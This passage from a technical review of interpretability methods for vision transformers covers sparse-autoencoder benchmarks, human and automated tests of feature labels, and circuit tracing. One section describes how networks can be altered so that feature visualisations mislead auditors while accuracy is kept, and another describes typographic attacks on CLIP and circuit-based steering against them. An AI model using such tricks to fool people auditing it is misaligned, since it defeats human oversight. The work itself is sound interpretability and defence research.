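If 100 photographs show a striped breast and the features are active on 80 photographs, 60 of which show one, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. An untrained SAE's score rose steadily with dictionary size, as expected from the example with 10,000 random features, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the untrained SAE's score from the trained SAE's.

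A feature that matches a label could still be responding to something that often accompanies it. One "sports ball" feature, for instance, responded to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. The researchers therefore used an image generator to change one property at a time, such as a bird's breast from solid to spotted. After filtering, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images covering 43 attributes, and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which one kind of object had been removed from the edited copy. If the "spotted" features are active on 20% of the originals and 60% of the edited copies, while the "solid" features drop from 70% to 40%, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

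This score fell to nearly zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, on both datasets. The matching score also fell clearly, but an existing monosemanticity score barely changed. Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, matching improved up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then dropped sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend medium-sized dictionaries. All the SAEs matched the labels less well than classifiers trained directly on CLIP's or DINOv2's output.

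Features matched to attributes that the edits should have left unchanged still switched on or off about 21% of the time for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, and some of it may reflect unintended changes to the images. They estimate that up to about 10% of the pairs of bird images their automatic filter accepted were faulty.

This benchmark can measure the difference between trained and random SAEs on a ViT, whereas Korznikov and colleagues compared them by eye. It shows that some features respond to the properties people assigned to them. But the researchers edited the images, not the features, so the results don't show that the network uses those features. The SAEs also describe only the final class token, so features in earlier layers remain untested.

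## Can people, or other models, say what a feature does?

An SAE's features come without names, so someone has to look at what activates a feature and decide that it means "stripes" or "snow". The simplest check is to ask people whether a feature makes sense. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, 16 students looked at features and neurons and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". Their answers record how understandable a feature seems. In a stricter test, people predict something new, such as which of two unfamiliar photographs will activate the feature.

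### Photographs and optimised pictures

Researchers usually begin with the photographs that most activate a unit, which can be a neuron, a channel of a convolutional network or an SAE feature. But properties rarely occur alone in photographs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) point out in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that a unit that responds to feathers will probably be most activated by pictures of birds, which also contain beaks, claws and blue sky.

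Feature visualisation is meant to isolate the property. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the unit's activation $a(x)$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \nabla_x a(x)$$

On its own, this tends to produce noisy patterns that mean nothing to people, so the program also shifts and rotates the image as it goes. Developers tuned such tricks mainly on InceptionV1, and the tricks transfer poorly to ViTs. Zimmermann and colleagues left ViTs out of their tests of synthetic pictures because the standard method gave incoherent results and the one published adaptation seemed to work only by adding large amounts of noise. *VITAL* (2025) reports cleaner pictures for ViTs but acknowledges that every method, including its own, has trouble with complex spatial arrangements. In a study described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people used synthetic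 pictures to judge which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would activate an output unit more. They found this significantly harder with a ViT than with two convolutional networks.

### Picking the right photograph

In Zimmermann and colleagues' task, a person sees nine images that activate a unit strongly, nine that activate it weakly, and two new photographs. The person has to pick the new photograph that belongs with the strong group, and guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

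The researchers compared nine models, including a supervised ViT-B and a CLIP ViT-B. The models ranged in size from 6.8 million parameters (InceptionV1) to 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each model and collected answers from 30 people for each unit, with more than 1,900 people taking part overall.

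When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. They did no better on any newer model than on InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old, and they did slightly worse on the ViT. Synthetic pictures helped less than photographs for every model tested with both.

The 80% probably overstates how well people understood the units, because the new photographs were the most extreme in ImageNet. For two convolutional networks, the researchers repeated the task with photographs from the 99th percentile, which still activate a unit more than almost all others. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic pictures they were close to chance. So people may recognise what activates a unit most without knowing how it normally behaves.

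People can also succeed by elimination. If the weak examples all show corn and one of the new photographs shows corn, the other must be the answer, whatever the unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured this by replacing the strong examples with images from the middle of each unit's range. People then scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a ViT-B/32, instead of the expected 50%.

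In the original study the ResNet had beaten this ViT by 83% to 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which puts the ViT ahead by about 26 points to 23. However, the reversal depends on the method of correction. If people who don't understand a unit still answer correctly at the baseline rate, the estimated shares who do understand are

$$\frac{0.83-0.60}{1-0.60} \approx 0.58, \qquad \frac{0.80-0.536}{1-0.536} \approx 0.57$$

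for the ResNet and the ViT, which is practically a tie. The control is a good reason to ignore small differences on this task, but it doesn't establish that the ViT is easier to understand.

### Replacing the participants

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the task with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. For a new photograph $q$, let $\Delta(q)$ be its average similarity to the strong examples minus its average similarity to the weak ones. If $q^+$ is the right answer and $q^-$ the wrong one, the predicted chance of a correct choice is

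$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a small share of the human results. A unit's score is the average over 20 such tasks. The scores had a correlation of 0.98 with human results across models and 0.80 across units, close to the limit of about 0.82 set by noise in the human data. They also predicted which untested units in two convolutional networks people would find easiest and hardest.

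The researchers could then score more than 70 million units in 835 models. InceptionV1 scored highest, and more accurate models tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. An initial, exploratory comparison showed no systematic gain from SAEs.

Zimmermann and colleagues also scored a ResNet-50 at different stages of training. The untrained network, which serves as a random baseline, already scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. A high score may therefore mean only that a unit is simple. The formula also includes the weak examples, so it probably rewards elimination, as the human task does.

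Other automated measures include those in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which score how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and whether they contain several distinct meanings. The paper compares these scores with people's judgements.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues also designed a test without a forced choice and applied it to SAE features from six ViTs, among them DINOv3 and SigLIP. They took 559 ImageNet photographs and chose the three features that mattered most to a classifier's prediction on each. Participants saw a synthetic picture of a feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly and heat maps of where it was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph or described it in a sentence. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people:

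| Model | Location | Description fits the images | Agreement between people | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S | 0.80 | 0.274 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 0.86 | 0.273 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 0.71 | 0.259 | 0.43 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 0.80 | 0.260 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 0.80 | 0.266 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 0.71 | 0.253 | 0.44 | 3.38 |

A location score of 0.5 means the click landed where the heat map had its average value, and a score of 1 means it landed on the maximum. For the second measure, a CLIP model compared each description with crops from the photographs. The chance level for this measure is 0.19.

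People understood the supervised ViT-B's features better than those of any of the four newer models, which are about the same size. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, although that model ranked last for location and agreement. The "Yes" and "Maybe" ratings in other studies may therefore be a poor guide to understanding. People located features more easily in models whose features are active in smaller regions (correlation 0.91 across the six models).

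The size of the gap is uncertain because the location score is calculated against a heat map, which is taken as correct. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a second heat-map method, the ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 0.064 to 0.014, though the ViT-B stayed well ahead of DINOv2 and SigLIP. Choosing features by their importance to an ImageNet classifier may also favour models trained to classify photographs.

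Six models are too few to support Colin and colleagues' further conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to performance, which they drew because no correlation was significant. Their correlation between ImageNet accuracy and location scores was −0.48, about as strong as the negative correlation found with the automated score across 835 models.

### Optimised pictures that mislead

A synthetic picture can have nothing to do with how a unit responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this happens. They took two units of InceptionV1, $F$, which responds to feathers, and $D$, which responds to doughnuts. They then trained a small classifier $E$ to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that occur during optimisation. With a very large constant $k$, a new unit $A$ combines them:

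$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big)$$

For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During optimisation, $E = 0$, so $A$ equals $D$ and the noise turns into a doughnut. The researchers applied this method to the whole last layer and could replace every unit's picture with another unit's. They could also make units' pictures show the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

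Their second method needs no classifier. Optimised pictures activate units far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added components that stay at zero until activation passes the highest level photographs produce. Optimising a picture for any of the 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then gave nearly the same result, and the network's accuracy did not change. An auditor who relied on the pictures would not notice the additions, though someone who read the weights might.

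Few developers would tamper with a network like this, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary InceptionV1. They compared the activations from a picture optimised for a class, such as "cat", with those from photographs of that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations differed about as much as those from photographs of unrelated classes. They became more similar only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures don't explain how the network processes photographs. This is convincing for the early and middle layers, but a picture could still correctly show what the final unit prefers.

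They also proved that a function's maximum and minimum, which are the most that optimisation can reveal, guarantee very little about its other values. For a general neural network, no method that predicts other values from these two points has a better worst-case error than always guessing halfway between the maximum and minimum. Like the impossibility theorem for heat maps, this result doesn't show how well the pictures work on typical networks.

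Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis, and combining it with other evidence. The account of InceptionV1's curve detectors meets this standard, since only one of its seven arguments relied on optimised images. The manipulations have so far been shown only on convolutional networks, but a ViT has everything the first one requires.

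### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

A written label is easier to use than a page of pictures, and language models can write thousands of labels. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) traces the usual procedure to a 2023 OpenAI study of language models. One model writes an explanation of a feature from examples of its activity, the explanation is scored by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other inputs, and the scores for individual features are combined into an overall score. A later system from EleutherAI, a research group, made the procedure about 150 times cheaper.

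The choice of examples can spoil a label. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that is active on pets and a test set with two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose the dogs activate it most and the labeller sees only them. "Dog", "pet" and "animal" all fit perfectly, but "dog" misses the cat and "animal" wrongly includes the bear. Showing the cat as well rules out "dog", but "animal" still fits every example. Only the inactive images can expose it:

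| Label | Active images that fit the label (recall) | Images fitting the label that are active (precision) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

The overlap (IoU) is the number of images that both activate the feature and fit the label, divided by the number that do at least one of these. A common evaluation shows people the images that activate the feature most and asks whether the label fits. This measures only recall, the share of activating images that fit the label, so "animal" would get a perfect score even for a feature that responds to only some animals. Klotz and colleagues, who predicted labels from features, used "precision" and "recall" the other way round.

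### Checking the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two checks and applied them to 18 scores. They start with a correct label, recorded as a list of the inputs it fits. In one check they delete half of these inputs at random, which makes the label too narrow. In the other they add as many wrong inputs as there are right ones, which makes it too broad. A good score should fall both times. The table gives the share of real neurons, from vision and language models, for which it did:

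| Score | Fell for a narrower label | Fell for a broader label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passes |
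| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Overlap (IoU) | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |

Most failures occur because features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 4 of 10,000 images, and a label fits those 4 and 4 others. The label is correct for 9,996 images, so its accuracy is 0.9996, but its overlap is only 0.5. AUC, the chance that a label fits a random active input better than a random inactive one, has the same weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues say the task of picking the right photograph roughly measures AUC, so the task may also fail to penalise an understanding that is too broad.

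Top-and-random sampling, common in work on language models, tests a feature's label on equal numbers of random inputs and inputs that activate the feature most. This study used 25 of each. If a label wrongly includes 0.2% of all inputs, there is about a 5% chance that the 25 random inputs contain any of them.

The researchers also scored right and wrong labels for neurons with a known function, such as those in a classifier's last layer. Correlation over all inputs separated them best, scoring 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for recall and 0.66 for correlation with top-and-random sampling. Passing the two checks is only a minimum requirement. Another problem, described in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), is that structural shortcuts in the data used to evaluate labels for language models could inflate a score.

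### Predicting activity patch by patch

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the label-and-predict score to vision. A language model can't read image patches, so they divided each image into a 4 by 4 grid and had a captioning model describe the texture, shapes and colours in each square. The language model Gemma received the captions from five strongly activating images, along with the feature's activity in each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote an explanation. It then received captions from ten other images, five strongly activating and five random, and used its explanation to predict the activity in all 160 squares. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

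When the researchers shuffled the captions, the average score for one SAE fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions carry the relevant information. They also had 16 people do the same task for two features, which responded to branches and water. Gemma's scores correlated with theirs at 0.62 across 14 images, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, and Gemma did better than the average participant on both features. But results from two features with such obvious meanings can't show that the score ranks thousands of features as people would.

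The procedure uses top-and-random sampling, which failed the check for labels that are too broad. The problem may be milder here, because strongly activating images also contain squares where the feature is inactive, and an overly broad label will often be wrong for those squares. A clear feature can also score low if the captions leave out what it responds to.

Chiaburu and colleagues then compared this score with six others on the SAEs described earlier. They found no link between it and monosemanticity, which measures how alike a feature's images are. Only three pairs of scores had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and all three involved the structure of the dictionary: the share of features active at once, how far feature directions lie from real activations, and how similar the two closest directions are. Two of these correlations were in the opposite direction from what the researchers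 expected.

Part of the disagreement may come from how they calculated monosemanticity. If $a_i$ is a feature's activity on image $i$, scaled from 0 to 1, and $S_{il}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $l$, their formula is

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq l} a_i\, a_l\, S_{il}$$

The formula divides by the number of all image pairs instead of by the feature's total activity. Suppose a feature is fully active on 10 of 1,000 images, all practically identical, and inactive on the rest. This feature is almost perfectly pure, but its score is 90/999,000, or about 0.0001. The formula therefore penalises rare features, which may be why the scores were so low. The researchers also measured similarity with a different encoder for each model, so scores for different models aren't directly comparable.

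Whether an SAE seems to help can depend on the choice of score. For the final layer of a DINO model on bird photographs, the network's own activations had a higher average monosemanticity than the SAE's features (0.060 against 0.050), but the SAE's features had a higher label-and-predict score (0.35 against 0.28).

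## How are circuits traced in a vision transformer, and how much do they account for?

To explain a classification using a feature, researchers need to show what produces the feature and what it feeds into, even if its label is reliable. They have traced these connections in vision transformers at two levels. Some link SAE features from one layer to the next to show what the network detects before it produces an answer. Others link whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks to show how information moves between them. In both cases, they then disable everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the network's behaviour remains.

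### Linking features from layer to layer

The best-documented feature-based method, from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, describes the residual stream at each layer using SAE features. The researchers trained SAEs on a supervised ViT-B/16, a CLIP model and a DINOv2 model, and accepted an SAE only if it left less than 15% of the vectors' squared length unexplained.

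The researchers labelled 200 features per layer in each model, 6,600 in total. Early-layer features often respond to a single patch, so the researchers looked at the patches that activated each feature most as well as at whole photographs. Colours and lines dominated the early layers, and objects became more common later. In the blind comparison, both the researchers and the 16 students rated features as more understandable than neurons in every layer. Ratings were lower in the middle layers, where some features responded to things like vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects.

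To connect the features, the method treats each one, averaged over all tokens, as a single node. Let $m$ be the score of the class in question minus the average score of all classes. The importance of the connection from feature $u$ to feature $d$ in the next layer is

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

where $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. Suppose a "stripes" feature has an activation of 2 on a zebra photograph and a median of 0. Each unit of it adds 0.5 to a "zebra body" feature in the next layer, and each unit of that feature adds 3 to $m$. The importance is 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3, which estimates how far $m$ would fall if the stripes feature lost its influence through this route. It is only an estimate, because the calculation measures both slopes at the photograph itself and assumes that they stay the same all the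 way down to the median.

The search runs backwards from the last layer, where it keeps the $k$ features that matter most to the class score. In each layer before that, it adds up each feature's connections to the features already chosen and keeps the $k$ with the highest totals. Earlier methods for language models counted a feature's connections to the whole next layer, including features left out of the circuit.

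With three features per layer, the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple is easy to read. Features for the colour green dominate from layer 0, the first layer, up to layer 5. A feature for round shapes appears in layer 6 and has become one for round fruit by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature that is active only for Granny Smiths combines colour and shape, and it persists to the final layer.

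Many of the arrows in this diagram probably represent very little computation. For each feature, the circuit always contained the most similar feature in the next layer, and in seven of the ten steps between layers, the strongest connection led to that feature. "Green" in one layer mostly leads to "green" in the next because the residual stream carries it forward. The study identifies two features in layer 3 that seem to combine into a new one in layer 4. Their cosine similarities to the new feature are 0.44 and 0.48 separately and 0.62 together. But another layer 3 feature alone has a similarity of 0.68, so this is weak evidence of a combination.

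Because the method averages over tokens, a red ball on a lawn could activate the same "green" and "round" features as a green apple, and the graph would not show that the colour and the shape came from different places. The graph also leaves out attention, and the researchers acknowledge that their method captures the effects of attention and feed-forward blocks only indirectly, through the gradients.

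### Curves and positions in the early layers

The same method can trace what activates a single feature by replacing the class score $m$ with that feature's activation. The researchers used it to check whether ViTs build curve detectors the way InceptionV1 does. They first drew synthetic images with a curve in every patch, varied the curve's angle and curvature, and recorded the features' responses. Each curve detector in the second layer responded to a particular angle, and together the detectors covered all angles.

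They then traced a feature that responds to the upper half of a curve. Features for colour contrast feed a line detector, line detectors feed a simple curve detector, and the line and curve detectors together feed the traced feature. CLIP and DINOv2 contain similar circuits. The order matches InceptionV1's, but this account rests on gradient estimates for particular images rather than on weights read directly.

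That account includes nothing like position detectors. To find them automatically, the researchers calculated how much information a feature's activity gives about a patch's place in the image. Detectors in early layers respond to a particular row, column or patch, while those in deeper layers respond to broader areas. Together they cover the whole grid. In the circuit for a feature that marks the left side of objects, narrow position detectors combine into a wider one, which is one of the inputs to the final feature.

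One of those inputs is an error term. Every layer has one, representing whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. So part of what produces the "left side" feature is unknown, even though the circuit includes it. Error terms also seem to contribute substantially to the Granny Smith circuit at two of the steps where the strongest connection did not lead to the most similar feature.

### Faithfulness, completeness and causality

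To test a circuit $C$, the researchers set all features outside it to their medians and run the network. If $G$ is the full graph and $\varnothing$ an empty circuit, then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness}(C) = \text{faithfulness}(G \setminus C)$$

Suppose the value of $m$ for a zebra photograph is 12 in the full network and 2 with every feature at its median. If the circuit alone gives 10, its faithfulness is (10 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.8. To measure completeness, the study disables only the circuit. If $m$ is then 3, completeness is (3 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.1. A low value is good, so the study reports one minus completeness, or 0.9. If other features could compensate for the loss of the circuit, disabling it might leave $m$ at 8. The reported value would then be only 0.4, although the circuit's faithfulness would still be 0.8.

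Both measures use only the final score. The study adds a third, causality, to test the connections inside the circuit. The researchers ablate the circuit's features in one layer and measure the percentage drop in the activity of its features in later layers.

The table compares traced circuits with random ones, averaged over 1,500 ImageNet photographs. The scores for random circuits are in brackets:

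| Measure (%) | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 94.1 (30.2) | 85.1 (27.5) | 82.3 (27.0) |
| One minus completeness | 99.6 (78.1) | 99.8 (90.1) | 99.7 (84.4) |
| Causality | 54.5 (35.6) | 54.8 (33.9) | 53.8 (31.1) |

The traced circuits are clearly more faithful than the random ones. Much of this success comes from correcting the gradients. Without that correction, the score for the supervised ViT was 74.2%. With circuits built from neurons instead of features, the full method reached only 61.4% on the supervised ViT and 32.4% on CLIP.

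The completeness measure does little to distinguish traced circuits from random ones. A random circuit scores 78.1% on the supervised ViT and 90.1% on DINOv2, so a score near 100% is less impressive than it sounds. On the supervised ViT, circuits of neurons chosen by a simpler method scored 95.2% for completeness but 23.0% for faithfulness, below the 24.9% that random neurons scored.

Causality lies between the two, with a gap of 19 points on the supervised ViT. Cross-Layer Attribution, a rival method designed for convolutional networks, did slightly better on causality, at 57.2%, but scored only 56.3% on faithfulness. So a circuit's parts can depend strongly on each other and still account for much less of the answer.

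All these percentages are averages over circuits of eleven sizes, from no features to all of them. This helps explain the high random scores, because disabling half of the features damages the network however they are chosen. The 94.1% is therefore not the faithfulness of the diagrams with three features per layer, and circuits small enough for a person to read could score much lower.

### Graffiti on a freight car

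Researchers can also test a circuit by acting on it and observing what happens. The researchers took seven ImageNet classes that an earlier study had linked to misleading cues, such as graffiti on freight cars and bird feeders next to hummingbirds. For each class, they traced a circuit with three features per layer for one photograph containing the cue. All seven circuits included the cue among their features. In the freight car circuit, features for graffiti, a container and wheels in layer 9 feed a "freight car" feature in layer 10.

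They then ablated the one misleading feature per class and tested whether the network still confused the cue with the class. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a photograph of the real class gets a higher class score than one that shows only the cue. Average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed (from 0.849 to 0.848). SpuFix, which analyses all the training images of each class, reached 0.917, so ablating a single feature found from a single photograph achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement.

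This is better evidence than a high faithfulness score, because the circuit led to an intervention that worked on other photographs. But the researchers knew in advance which cues to look for and picked the features by hand. They also didn't compare the result with ablating another feature from the same circuit. The experiment shows that these features carry the misleading information, but it could have worked even if only the last step or two of each circuit were right.

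### Removing connections one at a time

Żukowska and colleagues trace routes through the model instead of features. Their method, Vi-CD, adapts ACDC, the connection-testing method that did well on small transformers with known circuits. The nodes are the input, the attention heads, the feed-forward blocks and the class scores. A connection is any path through the residual stream from one node to a later one. Vi-CD limits the number of connections by having all the heads in a layer share one receiving node. By a direct count, a ViT-B with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer then has 2,041 connections, compared with 11,611 if each head received its input separately.

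For each class, the researchers take 128 correctly classified photographs, $x$, and copies with the object painted out, $\tilde{x}$. If $r_u$ is what node $u$ adds to the residual stream, node $v$ receives

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \big( i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \big)$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. The search starts with every connection in the circuit and switches them to the edited copy one after another. If a switch barely affects the target class's score, the connection stays out for good. Otherwise it goes back in.

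On the supervised ViT-B, the circuits kept nearly perfect accuracy on their class with about 200 connections, under 10% of the total. The best competing method, an improved version of edge attribution patching, needed roughly ten times as many for comparable accuracy, and the basic version did little better than removing connections at random. ACDC had no such advantage on the small planted circuits.

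"Faithful" has a weaker meaning here than in the residual replacement study, because Żukowska and colleagues measure accuracy rather than the size of the class score. If the zebra score falls from 12 to 7 while the next-highest class stays at 6, accuracy is unaffected, even though the score has dropped by about 40%. The test photographs also all belong to the target class, so a circuit that pushed every image towards "zebra" would pass. The researchers partly address this by merging the circuits of two classes and showing that the merged circuit can tell those classes apart without further training.

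The choice of edited copy also limits what a circuit can contain. Painting out the zebra leaves the savannah in place, so a connection that carries only information about grass has nearly the same activation in both runs, and the search will discard it. A zebra circuit could therefore look sufficient even though the background, which the network receives in both runs, supplied part of the evidence. Żukowska and colleagues chose this design to find routes that carry information about the object, but it makes Vi-CD unsuitable for finding cues such as a savannah background. The other method could detect such cues because it compares each feature with its median over many kinds of image.

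A different comparison would give a different circuit. Replacing the zebra with a plain horse should single out the connections that carry stripes, whereas replacing it with empty savannah also brings in every connection that signals an animal. The two circuits explain different things and neither is more correct, so a claim that "the zebra circuit" has 200 connections is incomplete without the comparison used to find it.

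### Steering against misleading words

The Vi-CD researchers also traced circuits for typographic attacks, such as the "phone" label that misleads CLIP about an apple. They used the photograph with the word as $x$ and the same photograph without it as $\tilde{x}$, so the circuit consists of the connections through which the word affects the answer. They did this for 13 words that fooled an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 fairly often.

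For each node that sends information along the circuit, they calculated a direction $v$, the average difference between its normalised activations with and without the word. While the network runs, they subtract that direction from the node's output $h$, but only where it is present:

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\right) v$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength. The table gives the averages for three ways of placing the text:

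| Placement | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy on clean images, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The researchers report the results at the strength that cuts attack success by 90%, so they largely chose the size of that drop. The loss of accuracy is more informative. It was about one percentage point in two cases and seven in the third. Accuracy on photographs with one large word rose from 34.7% to 50.0%, so the network corrected some of its errors rather than only making different ones.

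Steering the same number of random connections damaged accuracy about as much but reduced attacks far less. Steering connections from outside the circuit sometimes made the attacks more successful. Because the effect depends on which connections are steered, these results are good evidence that the circuit carries the misleading word. They are weaker evidence about how the network reads the word or why the word outweighs the object, since $v$ would remove the word's influence even if nobody knew what the heads do with it.

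A second experiment shows why random controls matter. Żukowska and colleagues steered CLIP's circuits for weapons to stop it from matching harmless photographs with captions edited to mention dangerous things. The error rate fell from 11.7% to about 5%. Steering random connections also lowered it, to about 9%, so roughly two fifths of the improvement did not depend on finding the right circuit.

### Circuits that change with the photographs

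To see how repeatable their circuits were, Żukowska and colleagues traced each class 20 times with different sets of 128 photographs. They measured the overlap between two circuits $A$ and $B$ as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap was between 0.6 and 0.8. For two circuits of equal size, this means they share 75% to 89% of their connections. Two random sets, each with 10% of the network's connections, would have an overlap of only about 0.05. Across the classes, 34.5% of connections appeared in at least 90% of the runs. Connections from attention heads were the least stable. Similar classes had similar circuits. For example, the circuits for two breeds of corgi shared far more connections with each other than with the circuit for a revolver.

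Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to redundancy. Suppose two heads both pass on information about stripes and either one is enough. When the search removes the first head's connection, the score barely changes, so the search discards it. The second head's connection is then essential, so the search keeps it. A small change in the photographs could reverse which head is kept, and either circuit would leave out a head that passes on the same information. But at least some of the disagreement is probably sampling error, because the overlap between runs rose steadily as the researchers increased the number of photographs from 8 to 128.

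If later parts of a ViT make up for an ablated head within the same run, as they do in language models, a connection that normally contributes a lot could look dispensable during the search. Measuring the circuit's accuracy when it runs alone would not reveal the mistake. Completeness is a better check because it measures what the rest of the network can still do when the circuit is disabled. But random circuits score high on completeness, so the published values are a poor guide to how much compensation takes place.

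In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) directly address the dependence of circuits on the photographs used to find them. They cite earlier work on language models in which circuits changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts. Their method works with any circuit-finding program. It makes many random subsets of the photographs by deleting each one with probability $p$, runs the program on every subset, and counts how often each part of the network appears in the circuit. The method includes a part if it appears in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs, and excludes it if it is absent from more than that fraction. Otherwise the method abstains, and the final circuit omits the part.

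This procedure comes with a guarantee. Suppose someone changes $r$ photographs. The change can affect a run only if at least one of them survives the random deletion, which happens with probability $1 - p^r$, so a part's expected share of the votes can shift by at most that much. A majority can't flip if the shift is no larger than $\tau - 0.5$, which gives

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

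With $\tau = 0.9$ and $p = 0.9$, the formula gives 4, so adding, deleting or swapping any four photographs will not overturn a decision. This guarantee has a small chance of error because the method estimates the votes from a finite number of runs. With $p = 0.5$, the formula gives 0. A useful guarantee therefore requires deleting most of the photographs in each run, and an average run on a set of 128 would use only about 13.

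Anani and colleagues tested the method on ResNets, a ViT-B/16 and the language model GPT-2. For the image models, they built circuits from neurons rather than connections. In the best cases, certified circuits were 56% more accurate than ordinary ones on unusual kinds of image and used 41% fewer neurons. A circuit for the African crocodile, for example, kept neurons for teeth and dropped one for birds.

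The guarantee covers only changes to a few photographs, so a certified circuit can still be wrong. If almost every zebra photograph in the set shows savannah, the vote will always select neurons that respond to savannah, and the method will certify them. A different neutral value or scoring rule could also change the circuit. Certification does remove one source of arbitrariness, and the better results on unusual images suggest that this source was making the circuits worse.

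### Named concepts and circuits read from weights

Two more recent methods from overlapping teams are meant to reduce the manual work. *Inside the Visual Mind* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ViSAE, a set of tools that names features automatically and then links them. The team assembles 64,000 images and a vocabulary of 16,000 concepts, ranging from colours and edges to actions such as jumping. They train SAEs on these images and use CLIP to match each feature with a concept from the vocabulary.

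ViSAE traces a circuit by setting one concept to zero, rebuilding the layer's activations from the remaining concepts, running the next block of the network and recording which concepts there become weaker. For a photograph of a school bus, the resulting graph leads from colours through "vehicle" and "lights" to "bus" and "school". Unlike the gradient formula, this method doesn't assume that slopes stay constant, because it changes the activations and measures the result. But it measures effects only one layer ahead, and a strong effect on the next layer may have little influence on the final answer.

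Li and colleagues also compared the concepts active in correctly and wrongly classified images from 38 classes and sorted the errors into seven types, including colour bias and confusing a part with the whole. The largest type accounted for 23.7%, which corresponds to 9 of the 38 classes. The comparison is useful for forming hypotheses about a network's errors, but it doesn't establish that the differences in active concepts caused them.

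Editing provides more direct evidence. For one photograph of a waterbird on land, the network predicted "landbird" with 54% confidence. Removing "tree" and "rock" changed the prediction to "waterbird" with 89% confidence, and strengthening them raised the confidence in "landbird" to 94%. The team reports that such editing improved accuracy in the worst-affected group of the Waterbirds dataset by 48.2%.

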